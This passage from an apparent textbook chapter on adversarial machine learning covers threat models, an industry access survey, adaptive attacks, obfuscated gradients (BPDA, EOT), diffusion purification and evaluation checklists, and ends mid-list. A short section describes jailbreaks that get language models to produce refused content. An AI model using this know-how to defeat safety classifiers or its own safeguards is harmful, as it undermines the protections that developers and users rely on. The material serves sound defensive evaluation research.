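Gilmer and colleagues reasoned mostly from plausible scenarios, whereas *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) examined actual attacks. A security company gave the researchers access to the records of its commercial detector for phishing pages, fake websites that imitate real ones to steal passwords. The detector uses image classifiers to recognise logos and login forms, and refers uncertain cases to human analysts.

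For the 40 most imitated websites, the detector referred 9,174 pages for review in July 2022. Two of the researchers went through about 4,600 of them to find 100 possible adversarial examples, which they then examined closely. Most of the tricks were crude. The attackers had restyled the company's name on 25 pages, blurred the logo on 23 and cropped it on 20. None of these tricks requires computing a gradient, and phishers have used similar ones for decades.

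However, the sample contains only pages that left the detector uncertain. An attacker who pushed the score as low as possible, as the attacker in the PDF experiments did, would produce a page that the detector confidently passes, so no analyst would see it. Apruzzese and colleagues write that they can't be certain how the attackers made the pages, and in the slides for a 2023 talk they concede that they cannot yet prove the claim in their title.

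They also object that researchers attack a model, while criminals have to get past a whole system. Facebook's defence against spam has four layers. The first three look for automated behaviour, fake or stolen accounts, and unusual patterns of activity, and the last contains the image classifiers that researchers like to attack. Someone who sends a thousand slightly different versions of a picture to find one that works is likely to trip the automation check first, and blocked attackers usually can't tell which layer stopped them. Apruzzese and colleagues found 88 papers on attacks and defences at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, and only 20% of them included experiments on real machine-learning systems.

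One proposal is to replace fixed budgets with estimates of the resources an attack takes, including people's time. This is sensible but hard to do. In a 2021 contest to get ten phishing pages past seven detectors, four teams achieved a perfect score. The two winners used 320 queries and finished on day 42, while the third-placed entrant, working alone, used 608 and finished on day 12. The winners' attack therefore took fewer queries but more days. However, they deliberately waited to see how the others were doing, so the 42 days overstate their work. The fourth-placed team used 9,982 queries, apparently with an automated method that took little human effort.

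### What outsiders can reach

Grosse and colleagues put the question to defenders in an anonymous survey of people who work with AI in industry. They recruited 271 participants between April and July 2023 through personal contacts, social media, Slack groups and LinkedIn. The 43 questions included some about what a third party could see of the participant's system or do with it. These are the shares who reported public access and no access; the rest gave other answers or none.

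| | Open to outsiders | Not accessible |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 6.6% | 71.6% |
| Model parameters | 7.7% | 75.5% |
| Test queries | 39.5% | 48.1% |
| Model outputs | 49.1% | 37% |

A white-box evasion attack needs access to both the model and its inputs, and only 4.1% of participants reported that outsiders had both. The figure rose to 34.6% when the attacker did not need to know the model. Projected gradient descent, the standard test, therefore assumes access that outsiders rarely have.

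Query limits tended towards the extremes. About 16% of participants allowed fewer than 100 queries and about 16% allowed any number, while only 4.8% allowed between 100 and 1,000. Yet Grosse and colleagues found that 8 of the 11 black-box evasion attacks they looked up needed between 100 and 1,000, a mismatch that also arises for query budgets in model stealing. They conclude that research is often too generous to the attacker. That is fair for white-box access, but the 4.8% figure overstates the mismatch in queries. An attack that needs 1,000 queries is also possible where the limit is higher, and another 24% of participants reported a higher limit or no limit.

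The percentages are rough. Grosse and colleagues put the margin of error at about 6%, but that assumes a random sample, and their participants were volunteers, mostly from Europe and North America. The answers also cover only the access that participants knew about, and someone who breaks into the company's servers gets the parameters regardless. Access is only a precondition for an attack, so the survey can't show how many of these systems an attacker could fool.

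### Does failure within the budget matter in practice?

Carlini and colleagues, again including Goodfellow, accept much of this criticism. They call the ℓp threat model "highly limited", citing Gilmer and colleagues, but defend it partly because it is precise. They also argue that a lack of robustness to small changes "almost certainly" implies a lack of robustness to realistic attacks, even though robustness to small changes doesn't imply robustness to realistic attacks.

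The reasoning works when the realistic attacker can do everything the restricted one can. The person pirating the boxing video can crop it, add a border, film it off a television screen or change each pixel by a tiny amount. If tiny changes are enough to defeat the copyright filter, a pirate who can find them will defeat it, whatever other options are available.

Malware doesn't fit this pattern, because small changes to the features may be impossible. For example, a PDF detector might compute the score 2s + a − 1, where s is the number of scripts in the file and a is the number of attachments, and flag the file if the score is zero or higher. A malicious file with one script and no attachments scores 1. Removing the script would lower the score to −1, so the detector fails the standard test with an ℓ0 budget of one feature. But if the attack depends on the script and the attacker can only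 add things to the file, the score can never go down, so the detector is completely robust to this attacker.

That doesn't prove the detector is safe. Gilmer and colleagues find it implausible that malware authors would limit themselves to small modifications of an existing file. An attacker who finds a way to do the same damage without a script gets past the detector, however much the new file differs from the old one. The detector is safe only if no working malicious file gets a negative score, and neither passing nor failing the ℓ0 test settles whether one does. Carlini and colleagues warn that papers often assume the attacker can set the model's features directly, which can be difficult for malware.

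The inference also weakens when the attacker has no access to the model. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) deals with network intrusion detection systems. It describes gradient attacks as impractical there, since attackers don't have the gradients, outsiders have no intended way to query the system, and the features constrain one another. It regards simple blind changes, which need neither knowledge nor queries, as the more practical threat. (This also suits its own case against expensive defences.)

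A blind attacker may fail to find a harmful small change even when one exists. In the linear example with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2, an attacker who moves each feature by the full amount has eight combinations of up and down. Only one flips the prediction, so a single random guess succeeds one time in eight. With hundreds of pixels, the effects of random changes mostly cancel out, and the chance of success can be negligible.

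But few attackers have to guess at random. They can train a substitute model and attack that instead. Carlini and colleagues note that adversarial examples often work on other models too, even ones with a different architecture and training data. In the survey by Grosse and colleagues, 48.1% of participants said they took a third party's model and trained it further on their own data. If the original is public, an attacker can download it and start from something close to the target. How well attacking a substitute works without any knowledge of the target's model or data is an open question, and Grosse and colleagues ask for more research on it.

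The claim by Carlini and colleagues is therefore well supported for images, as long as the attacker can query the model or build a good substitute. Their "almost certainly" is too strong for malware and for attackers with no access. The budget also has uses that don't depend on a real attacker. Carlini and colleagues want to measure how far machine perception lags behind human perception, and for that purpose it doesn't matter whether anyone would alter a stop sign by a few shades. Gilmer and colleagues accept such research but criticise papers that claim to make systems more secure.

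### Language models

Despite its faults, the ℓp budget gave image researchers a common problem to work on. Research on language models has no budget as widely accepted. In the position paper *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that the field's problems are now less clearly defined, harder to solve and harder to evaluate. They worry that another decade of work may bring little progress, since progress was slow even on small changes to images.

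Distance between texts makes a bad budget because it does not track meaning. Adding the word "not" to an instruction is about the smallest possible edit and reverses its meaning, while a paraphrase can replace almost every word and keep the meaning. Image researchers could mark answers automatically because they assumed that a small change keeps the true label. That assumption fails for text even when the change is a single word.

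Many attacks on language models don't start from an original input, so there is no perturbation to measure. In a jailbreak, the attacker writes a prompt to get a model to produce something its developer trained it to refuse, such as instructions for making a weapon. The prompt can have any content and length, which puts the attacker in the last row of the table of attackers above. Success is also harder to define than for a digit classifier, which is wrong if it reads a 3 as a 7. Someone has to judge whether a vague or partly incorrect answer about weapons counts as harmful, and papers that use different criteria will report different success rates for the same attack on the same model.

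A tester can still limit, for instance, the length of the prompt or the number of attempts, which makes results comparable between papers that use the same limit. Such a limit does not ensure that an altered prompt is equivalent to the original, which a small ε was supposed to ensure for pictures, so people or another model still have to read the answers.

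## What makes an attack adaptive

Within a threat model, the tester still has to choose an attack. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, argue that any paper proposing a defence must at least attempt an adaptive attack. By their definition, an attack is adaptive if it meets three conditions:

- The attacker designs it after the defence is complete, down to the last setting.
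- It exploits knowledge of the defence.
- Nothing restricts it except the threat model.

A static attack is an existing attack that the tester runs without changing it to suit the defence. An adaptive attack must be designed for the defence it tests, so it can stop being adaptive when that defence changes. If researchers use an attack to find a weakness in their own defence and then repair the weakness, they need to design a new attack for the repaired version.

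A white-box attack is adaptive only if the attacker uses what they know about the defence. An attack known to be strong may still be static, since its reputation usually comes from its success on other models. An adaptive attack must still stay within the perturbation budget, but Athalye and colleagues reject limits on the attacker's computing power, such as a cap of a few thousand steps. They argue that a defence is no more robust if an attack takes ten seconds instead of one. This argument applies to computation on the attacker's own machine but not to a query budget, because the defender can count queries and refuse them.

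### Three borderline cases

Suppose a tester has full access to a defended classifier and runs projected gradient descent on it with the default 20 steps. The attack is white-box but static, since the tester would have run the same attack on any other classifier. Carlini and colleagues warn that researchers have tuned such default settings only on existing defences, so the settings may well work poorly on a new one. The same run would be more convincing if the tester had first looked for reasons the attack might fail on this defence and found none.

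An attacker can also adapt without white-box access. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested an attacker who knows the type of defence and how it was trained, but has neither its parameters nor the exact training data. They split a training set in half, trained a defended network on each half, attacked one network and tried the resulting adversarial examples on the other. Against one detector, the attack succeeded 98% of the time, with changes to the inputs only about 4% larger than those needed to do the same to an undefended network. This attack is adaptive because the attacker built a copy of the defence and designed the adversarial examples to beat it.

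An attack that broke an earlier defence is static if the tester runs it unchanged against a new one. If the tester modifies it for the new defence, it is adaptive but may still be weak. When Carlini and Wagner tested a detector that relies on randomness, they first adapted an attack that had beaten other detectors, but the detector still caught 60% of the adversarial examples. They then worked out why the attack had failed and wrote a different one, which succeeded 98% of the time.

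A static attack can succeed where an adaptive one fails. Athalye and colleagues describe a detector that measures how an input's distances to its nearest neighbours are distributed. Its designers attacked it by adding a term to the loss that penalised detection, but the attack never succeeded. The penalty's gradient was misleading because the nearest neighbours change as the input moves. Athalye and colleagues ignored the detector and made adversarial examples that the classifier got wrong with high confidence. The detector passed 97% of them as genuine, compared with 98% of unaltered pictures. "Adaptive" therefore describes an attack's design, and a defence that has survived one adaptive attack may still fail against a better one.

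### Why assume that the attacker knows the defence?

Carlini and colleagues take their answer from cryptography. Kerckhoffs' principle, which dates from 1883, holds that a system should stay secure even if the attacker knows how it works. The argument for adaptive testing then has four premises:

1. A security claim covers every attacker who fits the threat model, including future ones.
2. Some of those attackers will know how the defence works.
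3. An attacker who knows how a defence works can redesign an attack to suit it.
4. The failure of an existing attack is poor evidence that a redesigned one would fail.

Tests with existing attacks alone therefore can't support the claim. The first premise is what a security claim means. The fourth is an empirical question, and the experiments below provide evidence on it.

The second premise, Kerckhoffs' principle, is the easiest to dispute. Companies hide their defences, and Apruzzese and colleagues reported that attackers blocked by Facebook usually can't tell which layer stopped them. But this secrecy may not last, and a company whose method leaks has to invent a new one. Researchers can't rely on secrecy either, because they publish their defences. Carlini and colleagues apply the principle even to black-box threat models, in which the attacker may lack the parameters but still knows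 the algorithm.

The principle does allow some secrets. Encryption depends on a secret key, for example, while everyone may know the algorithm. Carlini and colleagues say that a legitimate secret should generally meet two conditions:

- The defender can easily replace it if it leaks.
- An attacker who queries the system can't extract any information about it.

Random numbers that the defence draws afresh for each input meet both conditions, if the attacker is assumed to know their distribution. A fixed list of numbers that the defence adds to every output meets only the first. An attacker who expects the scores 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 but receives 0.75, 0.18 and 0.07 can subtract to find the secret numbers, 0.05, −0.02 and −0.03.

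By this standard, a model's parameters are a poor secret. The owner can replace them only by retraining the model, and the experiment with two halves of a training set shows that adversarial examples made against one trained copy can also work against another. Attackers can also extract the parameters of simple models, as Tramèr and colleagues did. These are reasons to test defences in the white-box setting, even though few companies in the survey by Grosse and colleagues said that outsiders could see their models' parameters.

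Some papers test a defence against a "zero-knowledge" attacker, who doesn't know that the defence exists. Carlini and colleagues see no justification for this threat model. Resisting such an attacker is the bare minimum, and doesn't show that a defence can resist one who knows more. Carlini and Wagner included this attacker in their 2017 study only to show that some detectors failed even then. In the 2019 paper they regret not making that clear, and ask researchers to stop citing the study to justify the threat model.

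### Defensive distillation

Defensive distillation is an early example of a defence that passed static tests and then failed an adaptive one. It alters the last step of a neural network, the softmax, which turns the network's raw scores (called logits) into probabilities. For logits z₁, z₂ and so on, the probability of class i is

e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T)

where T, the temperature, is normally 1. A higher T makes the probabilities more equal. The defence has four steps:

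1. Train a network with a high temperature, such as 100.
2. Record the probabilities it gives for each training picture, for example 80% for a 7 and 20% for a 1.
3. Train a second network of the same design on those probabilities, again with T = 100.
4. Use the second network with T = 1.

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, hoped that distillation would make the network less sensitive to small changes in the input. They tested it with an attack that changes a few pixels at a time. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the attack's success rate fell from 95.89% to 0.45%. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, it fell from 87.89% to 5.11%. They attributed both drops to distillation's effect on gradients, which it could shrink by a factor of 10³⁰.

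In July 2016, Papernot and McDaniel reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that the defence also stopped the fast gradient sign method. The same month, Carlini and Wagner showed in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* that the defence did not work.

They found that the second network learns to cancel out the high temperature by making its logits about 100 times larger. The logits' average total size was 5.8 on an ordinary network and 482 on a distilled one. If an ordinary network gives two classes logits of 2 and 0, the probability of the second class is 0.12. With logits of 200 and 0, that probability is about 10⁻⁸⁷. Standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds this to zero, and the gradient becomes zero too. An attack that follows the gradient of the probabilities then has no direction to follow, even though the boundary between the two classes may be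 no further away.

Carlini and Wagner fixed the problem mainly by dividing the logits by 100 before computing the gradient. They also simplified the rule for choosing pixels. Against a distilled network, their version of the attack succeeded on 96.4% of MNIST digits and changed 36 pixels on average. Its success rate on an ordinary network was only 86%, but they had tuned it for distilled networks and say the comparison isn't entirely fair.

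Carlini and Wagner report in a longer paper, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, that the same remedy did not make the fast gradient sign method work. They couldn't explain why. A tester who had adapted only that attack might have concluded that the defence worked. The paper also introduces new attacks for the ℓ0, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ distances, and all three succeeded on every distilled network and picture tested. Distillation did raise the average ℓ2 change needed, from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. But a change of 0.60, spread evenly over the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 picture, alters each value by only about 1% of its range.

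### Ten detectors

Other researchers gave up on classifying adversarial examples correctly and tried to detect and reject them instead. In a 2017 study, Carlini and Wagner examined the ten detectors proposed in the first seven papers on this approach. They had to rebuild most of the detectors because seven had no released code.

They began with a static test, using their own ℓ2 attack on the classifier alone. Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their designers had believed. One, which uses the values inside the network, had caught 99% of the adversarial examples from two weaker attacks on CIFAR-10. It caught 81% of those from the stronger attack, but in doing so rejected 28% of genuine pictures.

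Another detector worked on MNIST because the attacks had left faint traces near the edges of the pictures, where pixels are almost always exactly zero. This difference between normal and adversarial pictures disappeared on CIFAR-10, whose pictures have no such border. Carlini and Wagner therefore recommend testing on more than MNIST.

For the adaptive test of a detector that is itself a neural network, they merged the classifier and the detector into one function with an extra class, "adversarial". If the detector's score is d, positive when it raises the alarm, the extra class gets the score

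(d + 1) × the classifier's highest logit

Suppose the classifier gives a picture the logits 5 for dog and 3 for cat. If d is 0.5, "adversarial" scores 7.5 and is the top class, but if d is −0.5, it scores only 2.5 and "dog" is the top class. An attacker who wants a cat picture to pass as a dog can therefore run an ordinary attack on the merged function with "dog" as the target. If the attack succeeds, it fools both the classifier and the detector. One detector had caught 98% of the static adversarial examples on MNIST. The merged attack evaded it every time, while the average ℓ2 change rose only from 2.05 to 2.31.

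This was the recipe that failed on the random detector. That detector runs the network many times, switching off a random set of its internal units each time, and flags the input if the outputs disagree. It measures disagreement in probabilities, not logits, and gradient descent works badly because the probabilities vary over several orders of magnitude. In their second attack, Carlini and Wagner instead fixed several random versions of the network and looked for a picture that fooled all of them.

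Carlini and Wagner conclude that an adaptive attacker can defeat all ten defences, but their measure of success makes the results sound more uniform than they were. They measured the average change an attack needed to make to an image, not robust accuracy. Against the random detector on CIFAR-10, the average change was 1.1, about five times as large as without the detector, though still invisible to people. The detector might have scored well on robust accuracy if attacks had been limited to a small enough change. Carlini and Wagner say it is the only one of the ten they did not completely break.

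### Three ways to hide a gradient

A gradient attack on a distilled network failed because the gradient had disappeared, not because the adversarial examples had. Athalye and colleagues looked for the same problem in newer defences. They call gradients obfuscated when the design of a defence makes them useless to an attacker, and distinguish three kinds:

- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, because the defence includes a step with no useful derivative or causes numerical errors.
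- Stochastic gradients vary from one run to the next, because the defence is random.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients shrink almost to zero or grow enormously, because the defence involves a long chain of computations.

The linear classifier with the score 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5x₃ illustrates the first kind. Suppose a defender rounds each feature to the nearest 0.1 before computing the score. The input (0.3, 0.1, 0.2) still scores 0.6, but rounding now removes any tiny change to a feature, so the gradient is zero. (At the points where rounding jumps, such as 0.25, there is no gradient.) A static gradient attack with a budget of ε = 0.2 that starts at this input has no direction to follow, so the score stays at 0.6. Random starting points hardly help, because the attack can't move away from them either and only about one in 170 gives a negative score.

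An attacker who knows about the rounding can ignore it when computing the gradient. Without the rounding, the gradient is (2, −1, 0.5), so the attacker lowers x₁ and x₃ by 0.2 and raises x₂ by 0.2. The result is (0.1, 0.3, 0.0). Rounding leaves this unchanged too, and the score is 0.2 − 0.3 + 0 = −0.1, so the defence has not protected this input.

Athalye and colleagues call this technique backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA. A neural network computes its output in a forward pass and its gradient in a backward pass. In the forward pass the attacker runs the real defence, and in the backward pass replaces the awkward step with a smooth one that behaves similarly. If the defence is a step g followed by a classifier f, and g(x) is close to x, the simplest replacement is the identity function, which leaves its input alone:

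∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at g(x)

The attack has to run the actual defence in the forward pass and use the replacement only in the backward pass. When Athalye and colleagues used the replacement in both passes, the attack became many times less effective against one defence and useless against another.

For stochastic gradients, the remedy is to average. If the defence applies a random transformation t to the input, the attacker follows the gradient of the average result, which equals the average of the gradients:

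∇ₓ E[ f(t(x)) ] = E[ ∇ₓ f(t(x)) ]

Expectation over transformation (EOT) averages the gradient over several runs. Suppose the gradient for one pixel is +3 in half of all runs and −1 in the other half. Its true average is +1, but an attacker who uses one run gets the wrong sign half the time. Averaging over ten runs reduces the error rate to about 5%.

An attacker can sometimes get past a long chain of computation with BPDA, which skips the chain in the backward pass. The attacker can also express the input in terms of other variables for which the chain has no effect, and search over those instead.

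### Nine defences from one conference

Athalye and colleagues tried these techniques on papers accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). They took all nine defences that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof, and kept to the threat model in each paper. Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients. The new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly. Four of the six show how large the difference could be:

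| Defence | Accuracy under the original attacks | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding, which turns each brightness value into a row of ones and zeros | 50% | 0% |
| Input transformations, such as rebuilding a picture from patches of clean ones | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, which moves a picture towards one that an image generator rates as more likely | 46% | 9% |

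Thermometer encoding resembles the rounding example, and BPDA defeated it. Defeating random resizing required EOT. The paper that introduced the defence had considered an attack over more of the random choices but dismissed it as computationally impossible. Another random defence, which switches off parts of the network, was originally tested only against an attack that takes a single gradient step. When Athalye and colleagues averaged ten gradients per step, its accuracy fell to 0%.

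The partial success was against Defense-GAN, which replaces each picture with the closest one that an image generator can produce. Defense-GAN kept 55% accuracy on MNIST under attack. Counting the nearest-neighbour detector among the six complete successes is slightly unfair, because it was not meant as a defence.

Some of the original papers contained signs that the attacks were failing for the wrong reasons. Thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training (training on adversarial examples) had 80% accuracy under a white-box attack, but only 67% on adversarial examples made for a different model. An attacker who knows more should do at least as well, so the white-box attack must have been poor. BPDA reduced the accuracy to 30%, lower than adversarial training achieved without the encoding. Defense-GAN reported an attack with no limit on the size of the change that succeeded less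 than 5% of the time on its strongest model. With no limit, an attacker can replace the picture entirely, so the attack should always succeed. Carlini and colleagues included such signs in a checklist the following year.

The two remaining defences used adversarial training and did not obfuscate gradients. Athalye and colleagues could not refute the claims made for these defences. One, by Mądry and colleagues, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with ε = 0.031. The other kept 15% with half that budget. Its original evaluation had also used a strong attack, so it had reported only 16%.

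### Purification with diffusion models

The same error has recurred in work on diffusion models, image generators that learn to remove noise step by step. A purification defence adds random noise to the input to mask any adversarial change, removes the noise with a diffusion model, and classifies the result. It resembles PixelDefend but uses a better generator.

The best-known version, DiffPure, was originally reported to have 70.64% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, according to *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025). Computing the exact gradient through dozens of denoising steps takes a lot of memory, so its developers approximated it. *ADBM* (2024) notes that later work found this approximation flawed, and that the re-tests also had shortcomings, such as too few steps or random samples.

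Many other papers on purification used BPDA, and *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) reports that most of them treated it as the strongest adaptive attack. They borrowed it from work on earlier defences. BPDA with the identity function suited the filters and compression of 2018, which barely alter a clean picture. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) shows that diffusion purifiers change even clean pictures considerably. This means g(x) is no longer close to x, so the approximate gradient is a poor guide for the attack.

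Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, returned to computing the exact gradient. To save memory, their software stores the picture after each denoising step and repeats one step at a time during the backward pass. They found several errors in earlier implementations. In some code, for instance, rounding probably made the denoiser run at slightly different times in the two passes. When they corrected the gradients but kept the usual test, which purifies the final adversarial example once, DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 48.05%, compared with 62.11% in an earlier re-test. They used only 256 pictures, so the new figure has a margin of error of about six points, which is smaller than the gap between the two results.

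Purification is random, so the same picture may be classified correctly on one try and wrongly on the next. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) had already argued in *DiffHammer* that a single try understates the risk from attackers who resubmit a picture. Kassis and colleagues therefore also changed the test. They purified each picture ten times and measured how often all ten answers were right and how often the majority vote was right. These are their results on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255 (about 0.031). GDMP is a purifier that uses the original picture to guide the denoising.

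| Defence and gradient | All ten right | Majority right |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure, BPDA | 32.81% | 72.27% |
| DiffPure, exact gradient | 17.19% | 39.45% |
| GDMP, BPDA | 27.73% | 53.52% |
| GDMP, exact gradient | 7.03% | 16.8% |

Comparing down a column shows the effect of the better gradient. Much of the difference between 48.05% and 17.19%, however, may come from the stricter criterion. If each purification of a picture has a 20% chance of giving a wrong answer, a single purification gives the right answer 80% of the time, but all ten do so only 11% of the time. The stricter figure is appropriate for a service that lets attackers try again, such as a spam filter. For a defender who can run ten purifications per picture, the majority vote is the fairer measure, and even by that measure the exact gradient nearly halves DiffPure's accuracy.

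*DiffHammer* and *DiffAttack* (2023) are attacks designed specifically for diffusion purifiers. Kassis and colleagues reran both with corrected gradients and found little or no advantage over a standard attack. Against DiffPure, the majority-vote results differed by at most three images out of 256. An adaptive attack therefore need not be elaborate, since the important adaptation here was to differentiate the whole defence correctly.

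The largest correction concerned MimicDiffusion, which generates a new picture from pure noise and uses the input only to steer the process. Its reported robust accuracy was 92.67%. The steering uses a gradient, which an attacker has to differentiate, and standard software doesn't do this by default. Kassis and colleagues conclude that the original test had no meaningful gradient. When they restored the missing part of the gradient and purified each picture 128 times, the majority vote was right for 25.78% of pictures, and all 128 answers were right for only 2.73%.

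Some of the robustness that remains comes from randomness. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) tests an attacker who knows the random draws in advance, and concludes that the purifiers evade effective attacks by chance rather than removing the adversarial change. Kerckhoffs' principle lets a defence keep fresh random numbers secret, so this attacker is stronger than the usual threat model allows. The result helps explain why the defence works when it does, but doesn't show that it fails under the usual threat model.

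Kassis and colleagues also built an attack that makes smooth changes across neighbouring pixels, which the added noise doesn't easily hide. It reduced majority-vote accuracy to between 0% and 3.13% for every purifier and classifier they tried. The attack limits a measure of how different two pictures look to people, rather than the largest change to any pixel (the ℓ∞ distance). Under Carlini and colleagues' rule for attack papers, it therefore doesn't refute a claim about ℓ∞ changes, though it should concern anyone who wants to use these purifiers.

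A newer purifier, *TARO* (2026), was tested against the same smooth attack and remained substantially more robust than two standard purifiers, whose accuracy fell to 0.0%. It also withstood adversarial examples that its developers had made against a version of DiffPure. That second test is static, since the examples were designed to beat a different defence. The smooth attack provides better evidence, but how much better depends on how thoroughly the developers reworked it to exploit TARO's own procedure.

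## Guidelines for evaluating a defence

Knowing what an adaptive attack is doesn't tell researchers how to design a good one, or how to notice that theirs is too weak. Carlini and colleagues tried to help with both in 2019. They set out general principles and a checklist of 25 items, drawn from mistakes they had seen in published evaluations. The first item tells readers not to follow the list mindlessly. Put in order, the advice amounts to a procedure:

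1. State the threat model. It should assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, and the paper should justify its choice of distance and ε.
2. Keep every attack within that threat model.
3. Try to break the defence. Attack all of it at once, from the input to the final answer, with a loss function that suits it.
4. Run sanity checks to find out whether the attacks are working properly.
5. Publish the code and the trained model, and report the clean accuracy and the settings of every attack.

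The third step is the hardest, because people must now do their best to break a defence they have worked to build. They should ask why existing attacks might not work on this defence and then change the attacks to address those reasons. A long table of similar attacks adds little. The basic iterative method, for example, is almost the same as projected gradient descent without the random starting point, so if one fails, the other probably will too. Adding an attack that uses no gradients, or one that uses only the predicted class, is more informative.

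Researchers who run several attacks should combine the results picture by picture. Suppose a model is tested on ten pictures, and one attack fools it on pictures 1 to 4 while another fools it on pictures 4 to 7. The model's accuracy is 60% under each attack alone, but an attacker who tries both succeeds on seven pictures, so robust accuracy is at most 30%.

The last step is to release what other people need to repeat the work. Carlini and colleagues ask for the same trained model that the paper tested, with a single command that runs the whole defence on one input. A conference paper rarely has room for every detail of a defence, and they report that in the 2018 re-evaluation of the ICLR defences, rebuilding them took five times as long as attacking them.

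### What the sanity checks detect

Many of the checks work because an attacker with more options can ignore the extra ones. For example, every image within 0.1 of the original is also within 0.2, so raising the limit can't make a properly working attack less successful. With no limit, an attack should always succeed, which is why the result for Defense-GAN looked suspicious.

| What should happen | Likely problem if it doesn't |
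|---|---|
| An attack with many steps beats one with a single step | The longer attack has a bug or an unsuitable step size |
| Success rises with ε | The attack is flawed |
| Success reaches 100% when ε is unlimited | The attack can't find adversarial examples that certainly exist |
| Doubling the number of steps makes no difference | The attack stopped too early |
| White-box attacks beat black-box attacks | The defence is hiding its gradient |
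| Gradient attacks beat random noise | The attack is missing adversarial examples that are easy to find |
| Adaptive attacks beat static ones | The adaptation doesn't suit the defence |
| The attack works once the defence's random numbers are fixed | Something other than randomness is stopping the attack |
| The attack works on a similar model without the defence | Some component not meant as protection is stopping the attack |

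The linear classifier that rounds its features to the nearest 0.1 fails at least two of these checks under a static gradient attack. The gradient at the input (0.3, 0.1, 0.2) is zero, so the attack fails however large ε is. But if ε is 1, the attacker could submit (0, 1, 0), which scores −1. Random noise also does better than the gradient attack. When ε is 0.2, about one random point in 170 gives a negative score, so the 10,000 random tries that Carlini and colleagues suggest would find about 59 adversarial examples.

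Some robustness claims cannot be true, whatever the attack. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 can turn every picture plain grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing. On MNIST, the median ℓ2 distance from a digit to the most similar picture with a different label is less than 9, so no defence can force an attacker to make a larger median change.

A failed check shows that the attack is unreliable, but the defence may still be sound. Carlini and colleagues call the items on their list neither necessary nor sufficient, because a useless defence could satisfy them all, while the defence by Mądry and colleagues, one of the strongest known at the time, fails some of them.

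### Thirteen defences tested again

Other researchers took up the advice. The survey by Machado, Silva and Goldschmidt (2020), *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification*, for example, bases its guidance for defenders partly on the 2019 paper. Testing habits had also changed. According to Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, the share of defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from close to zero in 2017 to one third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. (Florian Tramèr also led the 2016 work on stealing models through prediction services.)

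"On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses" examined thirteen defences from three leading machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, to find out whether the better-tested defences were really robust. Each had to illustrate a distinct idea, and if two seemed likely to fail in the same way, only one was chosen. The paper reports results for every defence initially selected, so none was left out because it held up.

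All thirteen failed to live up to their claims. The attacks used only known techniques, and researchers behind twelve of the defences confirmed the results. These are five of the defences, tested on CIFAR-10 with ε at about 0.031, except for the diverse ensemble, where it was 0.01:

| Defence | Accuracy under the original attack | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All with adversarial training | 50.0% | 0.16% |
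| Error-correcting codes, in which each network predicts one digit of a binary code for the class | 57% | under 5% |
| An ensemble of networks trained to disagree about the wrong classes | 48.4% | 0% |
| ME-Net, which deletes random pixels and reconstructs the picture | 35% | 15% |
| Mixup inference, which blends the input with other pictures | about 57% | 43.9% |

Adversarial training accounts for almost all of the respectable accuracy that mixup inference kept under the new attack, since the model it was protecting had 42.5% without the blending. ME-Net kept 15%. Its network had never trained on adversarial examples, yet it kept about 10% even without the random deletions. Tramèr and colleagues think that training on reconstructed pictures may help a little.

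The result shows that passing an adaptive test, even one that satisfied expert reviewers, was weak evidence of robustness. It doesn't show what share of all defences would fail, because the thirteen are not a random sample. "Nearly all" is also a generous count of the papers that tested adaptive attacks, since the case studies describe three of the thirteen as having no analysis of them. The result isn't a clean trial of the 2019 checklist either, because at least one of the papers came out in 2018.

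Many papers reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence without working out how to adapt it to the new one. Others reported results that should have prompted a sanity check. The paper on error-correcting codes, for example, reported almost 40% accuracy at ε = 0.5, where no classifier can do better than guessing. It cited the accuracy curve containing this result as evidence that the defence was not hiding its gradient. But the defence passed its scores through a series of exponentials and logarithms that made the gradient numerically unstable.

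The original evaluation of the diverse ensemble used attacks of only ten steps. Tramèr and colleagues tripled the step size, and accuracy fell from 48% to 26%. It fell to 20% with 50 steps and 10% with 250. Repeating the attack three times on each picture reduced it to 7%, and a different attack, which starts from a misclassified picture and moves back towards the original, reduced it to zero.

In 2025, researchers reported the same gap between static and adaptive testing in defences for language models.

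### Six recurring themes

The new attacks were consistently simpler than the ones in the original papers. Tramèr and colleagues prefer simple attacks because it is easier to see why one has failed, and they add complexity only when they need it. They also identify six more specific themes:

1. Attack the whole defence. One defence, meant to stop attacks that change a few pixels, compresses each picture before classifying it. Its developers had attacked only the classifier behind the compression. An attack on both together needed to change a median of 14.8 pixels, about the same as for an undefended network.
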